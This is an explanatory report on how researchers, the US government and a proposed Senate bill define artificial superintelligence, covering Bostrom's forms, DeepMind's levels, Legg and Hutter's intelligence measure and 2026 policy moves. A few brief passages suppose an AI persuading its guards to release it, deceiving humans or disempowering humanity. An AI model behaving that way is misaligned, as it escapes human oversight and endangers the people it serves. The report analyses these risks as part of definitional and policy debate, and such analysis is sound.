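# Artificial superintelligence: what it means, and how cognitive superintelligence differs from physically embodied superintelligence

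## What is artificial superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all domains. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s. Most definitions since then are about thinking, and they leave it unclear whether a machine must also be able to do physical work to qualify.

### Two founding definitions

A much-quoted early definition comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" rules out a machine with a serious gap in its abilities, and "any man however clever" compares it with the best person at each activity. Good, a statistician then at Oxford, reasoned that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones. He called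 this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He expected the machine to translate languages and perhaps to write fine poetry at high speed.

Good also guessed that the machine would be a vast artificial neural network. It would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, provided that its builders connected it properly to its "sensorium and motorium", meaning its input and output. In his account, the machine therefore needs some channel to the outside world to learn, but his test is only whether it surpasses people at intellectual activities, regardless of its physical abilities.

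Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The writer Vernor Vinge repeated that forecast in his 1990s essay *Technological Singularity*.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) tentatively defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most later writers start from this definition. Such an intellect could be a computer program or, in principle, a scanned brain running as software, a genetically enhanced person or a very well organised network of people. The word "artificial" in ASI limits the term to machines. Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, because he is interested in what it could bring about.

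Bostrom admits that his wording is loose in places. "Virtually all" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. "Humans" could mean typical people or the most gifted, and a chapter later he compares the system with "the best current human minds", which is a much harder test. Neither version is precise enough to determine whether a given machine qualifies, but both exclude a machine that excels at only one skill.

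### Why a chess program does not qualify

Bostrom gives the chess program Deep Fritz as an example of a system that falls outside the definition, because it is smart only within chess. Deep Fritz is a narrow superhuman system, meaning one that beats any human in a single domain. Such systems are old and common. Calculators outdo everyone at arithmetic, and bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. Wilks (2019) points out that without the words "many domains" in the definition, computers would have counted as superintelligent for decades. Bostrom does allow the word for a single field if the speaker names the restriction, as in "engineering superintelligence".

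Chess also shows why it is risky to infer general ability from a narrow feat. Expert play turned out to need only a surprisingly simple algorithm, as Bostrom notes, and that algorithm was no help in understanding a newspaper. In the 1960s, Good raised a related worry that a program might win "a hollow victory" over a grandmaster by using a stored opening trap. He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions, too many for memorized openings to help much.

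The same worry applies to modern benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A system may score high because it has general skill or because the answers were in its training data.

Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* grades a machine's performance within any one domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence must reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade covers cases like noughts and crosses, where a careful human can always force a draw, so even a perfect player cannot outperform one. This definition is stricter than "virtually all", because a machine that was only as good as people in a single cognitive domain would not qualify.

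### Some terms for present-day systems

In 2014, Bostrom wrote that essentially all the AI systems in use were narrow. That description fits less well now, largely because of language models. A language model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or draft a contract. A single model can handle many subjects, though not equally well. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps, such as searching the web, running code and checking the result, without a person directing each one.

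Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers have improved their models in large part by using more of it, so forecasts of future systems often start by estimating how much more will be available.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls between narrow systems and ASI. It means AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks, though authors set different thresholds. For Bostrom, matching humans in general intelligence means having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Authors also disagree about how far AGI is from ASI. Good thought the distance was short. A critic had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people already produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary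 intellect would not be worth the cost, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He offered no calculation for that figure, so it is best read as a hunch.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An intellect can exceed the human one in more than one way, and Bostrom distinguishes three.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but faster by what he describes as several orders of magnitude. His example is a detailed software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would complete a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The speed of existing hardware makes this more plausible. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while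 a microprocessor of 2014 ran at around two billion cycles a second. This ratio of about ten million does not convert directly into speed of thought, because the brain does far more in parallel than a processor does.

A mind like that would find the physical world very slow, because thinking faster doesn't make a cup fall faster or concrete set sooner. Bostrom imagines it watching a friend drop a teacup, which seems to take hours to reach the carpet. (At ten thousand times human speed, a one-metre fall would seem to last about 75 minutes.) He expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects, or else to use extremely small manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones.

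Collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom illustrates this with "MegaEarth", a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The collective route is easier for machines than for people because anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program, with its knowledge intact, as often as they like, whereas every newborn human has to learn from scratch.

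Numbers may not add up in this way. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, one commenter objected that the world now has vastly more trained composers than eighteenth-century Vienna had, but not a thousand Mozarts. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, arguing that a field can absorb only so many discoveries. Another commenter, who had worked on the material graphene, thought the easy results had run out. The first experiments were simple enough for many people to do, and each one after that was harder. Nobody in the exchange had data that could distinguish between the two explanations, and neither shows that a larger collective would gain nothing. But both are reasons to expect much less than a million times the output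 from a million times the people, and copies of a program working on the same problems might run into the same limits.

The third form, quality superintelligence, thinks at least as fast as a person and is "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom says its intelligence would be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Chimpanzees do not learn complex grammar even when humans train them intensively, because they lack the particular neural machinery. More chimpanzees or faster ones would not help. A quality superintelligence would have some further talent, comparable to language, that no human has. We can say little about what that talent would be because we lack it ourselves.

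Speed helps most with long tasks whose steps must be done in order, and having many minds helps with problems that split into independent parts. Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence are equivalent in the long run, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others, though he assumes that a superior mind can get things built.

### Does humanity already count?

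If "humans" in Bostrom's first definition means individual humans, then humanity as a whole already looks like a collective superintelligence. People working together far outperform any one person in virtually every cognitive domain. For example, an organisation can design and assemble a space shuttle, which no single person could do.

Bostrom avoids this problem by tying the threshold to a date. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any cognitive system of the early twenty-first century, including humanity as a whole, so present-day humanity does not qualify. He accepts that it could be regarded as approaching superintelligence by the standard of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, on the basis of population growth alone, since world population has grown at least a thousandfold since then. Speech, writing and printing strengthen the case.

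This definition is a stipulation, and it works, but it shows how much depends on whom the machine is compared with. Good's machine has to outperform any individual. A machine could do that in every subject and still achieve far less than several billion people do together, with their universities, laboratories and accumulated records. It could take years to go from surpassing any individual to surpassing humanity as a whole, or much less time if copying the machine is cheap and the copies cooperate well.

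### The leaking pipe

Neither of the founding definitions mentions physical power. The reasoning behind that omission is clearest in Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book. He writes that humans owe their dominance to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as intelligence along with book learning. He expects a machine with far more of all these to develop new technologies quickly, including medical nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes. On this view, a superintelligence would gain physical power through the technologies it invents, so a definition doesn't need to list that power.

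That may be right as a long-run prediction, but it is less informative about what the system can do when it first meets the definition. Suppose a pipe is leaking under a kitchen sink. A machine might identify the faulty joint from a photograph and write flawless repair instructions, completing every part of the job that can be done on paper. Somebody would still have to reach behind the cabinet, grip a corroded nut and feel whether it is starting to turn or about to shear.

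To do that itself, the machine would need a robot, a program-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things. The robot would need suitable actuators, which turn signals into physical movement, such as the motors in its joints. Using them would also take skill. The founding texts leave open whether that skill is part of "cognitive performance". A plumber's brain processes information while the hand works, so a broad reading could include control of movement as another cognitive domain. A superintelligence would then be expected to do well in any decent body it was given. A narrower reading would include only desk work. Wikipedia's article on superintelligence has allowed the word to apply to problem-solving systems such as translators, whether or not they are part of an agent that acts in the world.

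Cognitive superintelligence is far-superhuman ability at tasks whose inputs and outputs are information, such as proofs, code, plans and designs. Physically embodied superintelligence is far-superhuman ability that also includes sensing and acting in the physical world through machines the system directs. These working labels are not settled technical terms, and a writer who says only "superintelligence" may mean either. Embodied superintelligence requires everything cognitive superintelligence does and more, so evidence that a machine has reached the cognitive kind doesn't show that it can do physical work such as repairing a pipe. The rest of this report depends on how long that gap would last with a cognitive superintelligence working to close it.

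## How do researchers say where superintelligence begins?

Defining superintelligence as "better than humans" leaves open which tasks count, which humans the machine has to beat, and by what margin. Good chose all intellectual activities and the cleverest person at each, while Bostrom was less specific about both. Neither put a number on the margin. Two papers from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind set more exact thresholds, which differ widely. An older mathematical proposal scores machines without comparing them to humans.

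### Five levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, place AI systems on a grid. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows rank performance from Level 0 (no AI, such as a calculator) to Level 5. They define ASI as a general system at Level 5.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
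|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

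The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Levels of AGI" doesn't always apply this standard. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people don't have the skill of drawing. Compared with working illustrators, DALL-E 2 might have ranked much lower, since it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers.

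To earn a general level, a system must reach that standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may exceed it on some. Morris and colleagues define the human comparison group much more precisely than the tasks. They don't list the tasks or say what share counts as "most". They expect it to be a very high percentage but probably not 100, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

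"Levels of AGI" defines Level 5 as outperforming 100% of humans, but doesn't say by how much. A machine slightly better than the best person at every task would therefore reach the same level as one that was far better, though the first would lack the "significant margin" in Yudkowsky's definition. AlphaFold reaches the narrow version of Level 5, which covers specific tasks, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. The paper also allows for abilities that humans lack, such as communicating with animals or reading thoughts from brain signals. A machine with these abilities would outperform everybody at those tasks because no human can do them at all.

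### Beating a whole research field

A single ASI might run as millions of copies at once, as language models already do, which makes it hard to compare with one person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting a threshold so high that it hardly matters whether the system is one mind or many. The paper places AGI at roughly the level of the median human. To meet its definition of ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and learning available in 2010. It must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and do all this for virtually all tasks and fields of human activity.

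For 20,000 experts, that comes to 200,000 years of work, and the machine must do better in about one year. The authors compare groups of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They also idealise the group, so a machine cannot qualify just by avoiding the time that real committees waste. Members can come from the whole human population, and if one brilliant person would do better alone than any team, that person's result is the standard.

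A system that outperformed the best mathematician, the best lawyer and the best person in every other profession would reach Level 5, but it could still fall short of what a research field produces in a decade. Genewein and colleagues concede that even a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the gap between the thresholds probably reflects different purposes more than a disagreement. The levels are meant for comparing systems and assessing risks as AI develops, while the 2026 threshold is set far enough beyond AGI to make the routes between them worth discussing.

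### The human baseline moves

People with textbooks and better instruments can do more than people without them, so the standard of "better than humans" rises as human technology improves. If humans could use any technology they might ever develop, no machine could pass, because humans could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues therefore fix the technology at 2010 levels. They judge that tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 equipment could not build an ASI to solve the problem for them, though they give no argument for this.

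The drawback is that nobody can run the comparison. Today's experts cannot unlearn what they have learned since 2010, and no one will pay 20,000 of them to spend a decade working on outdated computers. An evaluator could only estimate what such a group would have achieved, perhaps from the record of real research fields.

A fixed human baseline is also wrong for some purposes. Morris and colleagues give the example of judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not be very informative, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. The researchers leave open whether the humans in a benchmark may use tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. A baseline that changes over time seems right for deciding whether to use a machine today, though dating when machines passed a threshold seems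 to require a fixed one.

Even what counts as human ability is not obvious. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, discuss a common distinction between tools and enhancements. A tool such as a calculator takes over the reasoning, so its owner gets a long multiplication right without becoming any better at mathematics. An enhancement changes how the person's own mind or body works, as Elon Musk and others hope brain-computer interfaces will do for thinking. On that distinction, such an interface would raise the human baseline while a calculator would not, even if their users arrived at the same answers.

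Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as a system that performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Suppose that a system solves 90 of 100 hard problems alone, and 97 with the help of a thousand experts. It does not qualify, because the experts still improve its results. A later system that solves 97 with or without them would qualify. This definition does not need to specify a date for the human comparison, because the experts can use whatever technology they have at the time.

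The paper calls this the "human obsolescence" definition and rejects it for two reasons. It could set the bar much higher, since people equipped with AI might still add something long after the machine had passed the 2010 standard. It also encourages readers to think that people would no longer matter, when people would still be needed to get results from the system that humans find worthwhile. The worry about misreading is fair, but it isn't an objection to the criterion itself. The criterion also has a practical advantage over the one the paper chose, because an evaluator could try it on a limited set of problems. Those problems would have to be hard enough that the machine couldn't get a perfect score alone, since that would leave people nothing to add.

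Yudkowsky similarly expects a superintelligence to be "efficient" relative to every human and every group of humans. It might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but nobody could say in advance that its estimate would be 10% too low, because it would already have allowed for any reason a human could give. If a person can think of a better way for the machine to achieve its goals, the machine will very probably not choose a worse one. Humans who cannot improve its estimates or plans have no cognitive work to contribute, so such a machine should also meet the obsolescence definition.

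### Legg and Hutter's measure

An IQ score gives a person's rank within a group. That is little use for machines, some of which may be many orders of magnitude more capable than others, in a group that changes with every advance in technology. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale. They condensed a range of expert definitions into one sentence, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned each part of it into mathematics:

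Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far. The agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Each μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The set E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided the rewards stay within a limit.

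V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in a given environment. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. To deal with this problem, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1, so each environment's rewards determine how much early success is worth.

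K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string generally has no short description. The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. This weighting is meant to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58.

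Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure. It would do superbly in the chess environment but badly in almost every other, and the chess environment has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

The measure does not depend on how an agent gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it did well enough across environments. They also give no extra credit for using fewer resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be as intelligent as the person, but no more so for having a smaller brain. The tenfold speed requirement in the 2026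 definition of ASI is slightly at odds with this, although Legg and Hutter both co-wrote that paper.

In a toy case with only three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Reward in environment 1 (weight 1/2) | Reward in environment 2 (weight 1/4) | Reward in environment 3 (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

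Agent A gets 0.45 + 0.05 + 0, and agent B gets 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1, so both score 0.5. But A is nearly perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the most complex one, while B copes in all three and does best in the most complex. The single score doesn't show this difference, which matters because real AI systems tend to be jagged, meaning far above humans on some tasks and below them on others.

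*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or social interaction, separately. An agent's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the agent must meet a minimum score in every family. If the minimum were 0.4 in each of the three toy environments, B would pass and A would fail in two of them. A definition that covers "virtually all domains" needs a rule like this, because an agent can have a high average and still do very badly in some domains.

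### AIXI, the upper limit

The highest possible score on the scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in, and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones, using the same 2^(−K) weights. After each observation, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because useful knowledge leads to more reward later.

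Even AIXI does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets a note for every "yes", so by the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying "yes" each time. But the man shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might say "no" and live, while AIXI would presumably say "yes" and be shot. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward on average across all computable environments with these weights.

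Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment, and the planning would take impossibly long even if one could. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains. They place ASI below AIXI on the scale and well above AGI. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot model itself or another AIXI as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues credit Meulemans and colleagues (2025) with extending the theory to address this limitation.

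They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, so a fair comparison would give it the model's training data. Even then, the model might do better on a particular benchmark. AIXI is certain to do better only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

However, the scale is hard to use for locating superintelligence because it doesn't show where humans fall. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would do. Because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. If not, a machine could beat every human on this measure without being superintelligent in Good's or Bostrom's sense. Genewein and colleagues take from the measure the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, where AGI and ASI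 are far apart and need no exact borders, but they don't apply the score literally.

### Who chooses the weights?

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the underlying computer the reference machine, and they acknowledge that changing it can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose that in another language the first toy environment takes two more bits to describe and the third takes two fewer. The weights become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Agent A's score falls to about 0.16 and agent B's rises to about 0.61, though the two were tied under the original weights.

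Legg and Hutter reply that translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages, and that the choice of language should matter little for highly intelligent agents. The second point looks right, since an agent that earns 0.9 in all three environments scores about 0.79 with either set of weights. But it is hard to rank agents that do well in some environments and poorly in others, and in this example a change of two bits was enough to separate them. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only very simple reference machines, and admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

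Critics have also cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not weight problems equally, which seems sufficient. A harder objection is that most computable environments have nothing to do with our world, so a machine with a good average score across them may not be useful. Genewein and colleagues reply that the set could be restricted to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, but a softer version would keep every environment and give the relevant ones more weight. Either way, someone has to decide whether composing music counts for more than proving theorems, which is the kind of judgement Legg and Hutter had hoped to remove.

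### Testing above the human level

Legg and Hutter offer a definition of intelligence, not a test for it, and they use randomness to explain why the two should stay separate. A random sequence has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical checks. If those checks were the definition, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. For intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest a test that generates programs at random, puts the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weights the results by complexity. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the test would use a substitute that also accounts for running time.

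Hernández-Orallo had already produced a simpler test along these lines, the C-Test, which grades letter puzzles by their complexity. An easy puzzle is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two series alternate and the next letter is g. The results were intuitively reasonable when people took the test. A test like this could in principle measure ability above the human level, because the examiner starts from the rule and knows the answer even if no person could find it. But it only tests pattern-spotting in a fixed list. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the agent never has to act and deal with the consequences.

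Tests built from ordinary human tasks cannot measure how far a machine exceeds human ability. Morris and colleagues write that testers can show a system has not reached a given level of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. They envisage a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks until any undiscovered failures are too unusual to matter in practice. At Level 5, testers would instead have to look for anyone who can still beat the machine. Once they can find nobody, a slightly superhuman machine gets the same result as a vastly superhuman one.

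*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. The taxonomy should help researchers decide which tasks belong in an AGI benchmark. It is less useful for ASI because it leaves out abilities that humans lack, and those abilities would distinguish Bostrom's quality superintelligence.

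## How do governments and companies use the word?

In September 2026, the word "superintelligence" acquired two meanings in American politics that differ from the research sense. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it for all AI, including kinds that have existed for decades, while two members of Congress proposed prison sentences for building superintelligence. AI companies also use the word, usually without giving a testable threshold.

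### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. The order requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

Section 3 of Donald Trump's executive order defines "Super Intelligence" as an existing federal statute defines artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the statute covers any machine that works towards "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding something that affects its surroundings, whether these are real or virtual.

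This definition has no minimum level of ability. A spam filter counts as Super Intelligence because it predicts whether a message is junk, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that decides where to turn. Even Bostrom's counterexample, the chess program Deep Fritz, qualifies. Machines that set their own goals are the most likely to fall outside the definition, because the statute refers to objectives that humans have defined. A lawyer could argue that these machines are still covered because people would have chosen the original training objective, so the gap may be small. But it is an odd gap, since an AI pursuing its own goals is what many people fear when they talk about superintelligence.

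Trump gave his reason at the United Nations a week before he signed the order, saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, says the new name conveys what the latest technology can really do. Public opinion probably mattered too. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's image, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order's stated purpose concerns "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced ones, but its definition also covers spam filters.

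Agencies began to comply almost immediately. By the day after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the federal government, had renamed the AI web page it has had since 2017 *Super intelligence*. A link just below the title still leads to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The White House also used the term for America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. An announcement that a federal agency has adopted "Super Intelligence" is therefore no evidence that anyone has built what Good or Bostrom described.

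The order does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it places no obligations on private parties and carries no penalties. Trump has talked as if it went further. In October he posted that the White House considers people who keep saying "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on the stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory.

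The SEC could press companies to use the term "super intelligence" by issuing staff guidance or questioning the wording of their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and an analysis of its costs and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The free-speech organisation FIRE argues in *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?* that forcing companies to adopt the president's view of a technology would raise serious First Amendment problems, though the government can tell its employees what to write in official documents.

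### The proposed legal definition

The definition borrowed from the statute may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". Kratsios must also assess whether that definition should modify, expand or replace the current legal definition of AI.

No draft seems to have become public by early December 2026. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order does not say whether the proposal will be made public, as Arnold & Porter note. Either way, only Congress can change the statute, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections. They are unlikely to prioritize a Republican president's preferred name for AI.

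Even a new definition might be far from the research sense. Trump asked for one that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. Word processors arguably amplify human ingenuity already. That section doesn't require a machine to outperform people at anything, so Kratsios could follow his instructions and still propose a definition that today's chatbots meet. A new definition could still matter a good deal to companies. If Congress replaced the existing definition with a narrower one, some products could fall outside laws that now cover them, and a broader one could bring new products under those laws.

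### The bill to ban it

On 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, an AI is an artificial superintelligence if it either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

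The cognition test had been stricter on developers earlier in the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, would have covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognition across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. It also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. This would matter for a model that has dangerous abilities but refuses to use them, if a little extra training could remove the refusals. The later press release mentions neither point.

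The new wording has the same ambiguity as Bostrom's, since "human" could mean a typical adult or the best person in each domain. The release specifies no margin either, so a tiny advantage would seem to qualify. These ambiguities are more serious in a criminal law than in a research paper, because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

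The disempowerment test covers some machines that the cognition test misses. For example, a system could be superb at designing pathogens and persuading laboratories to make them, but poor at almost everything else. It wouldn't exceed human cognition in most domains, yet it might be able to kill most of humanity. A vast fleet of autonomous weapons could also qualify, even if its software had little or no general intelligence.

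Conversely, a system might be slightly better than people at mathematics, law and most other intellectual work, but run on an isolated computer with no realistic way to seize power. It would meet only the cognition test. Someone who thinks any highly intelligent machine could persuade people to release it may doubt that such cases exist. They are easiest to imagine when the machine is only a little more capable than the people guarding it.

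Neither test requires the machine to have a body. The disempowerment test concerns effects in the physical world, but it is less clear how much of the work the machine must do itself. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, the bill's test is whether the system can "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A machine with no robots could qualify if directing human accomplices counts as executing a plan, but far fewer systems would qualify if the machine must carry out every step itself.

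Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether an AI could disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to rely on warning signs. The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. These abilities are easier to test for, but deception is a very broad category that, read literally, would include a poker program that bluffs.

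### A computing threshold for "advanced AI"

The bill separately defines "advanced AI" by the amount of computing used to train it. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the threshold is 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

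This number is the bill's threshold for advanced AI, which is separate from its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established safety rules. During the pause, developers could not train or modify the systems covered, or deploy any that they had not already released. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, however little computing went into it.

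The two definitions are useful at different times. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but usually learns how capable a model is only afterwards, when the model may already be illegal. The number of operations is also a poor guide to ability. Better algorithms could produce a superintelligence with fewer than 10^25 operations, while a badly designed training run could use ten times as many and produce nothing useful. These problems are presumably why the bill also requires developers to submit plans before they start and to get approval before they release a system to the public.

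Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in a Republican Congress, where it was unlikely to pass. Both versions went to committees and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda on "day 1", so a new version is likely.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

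The best-known call for a prohibition sets a higher threshold for superintelligence than the bill does. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

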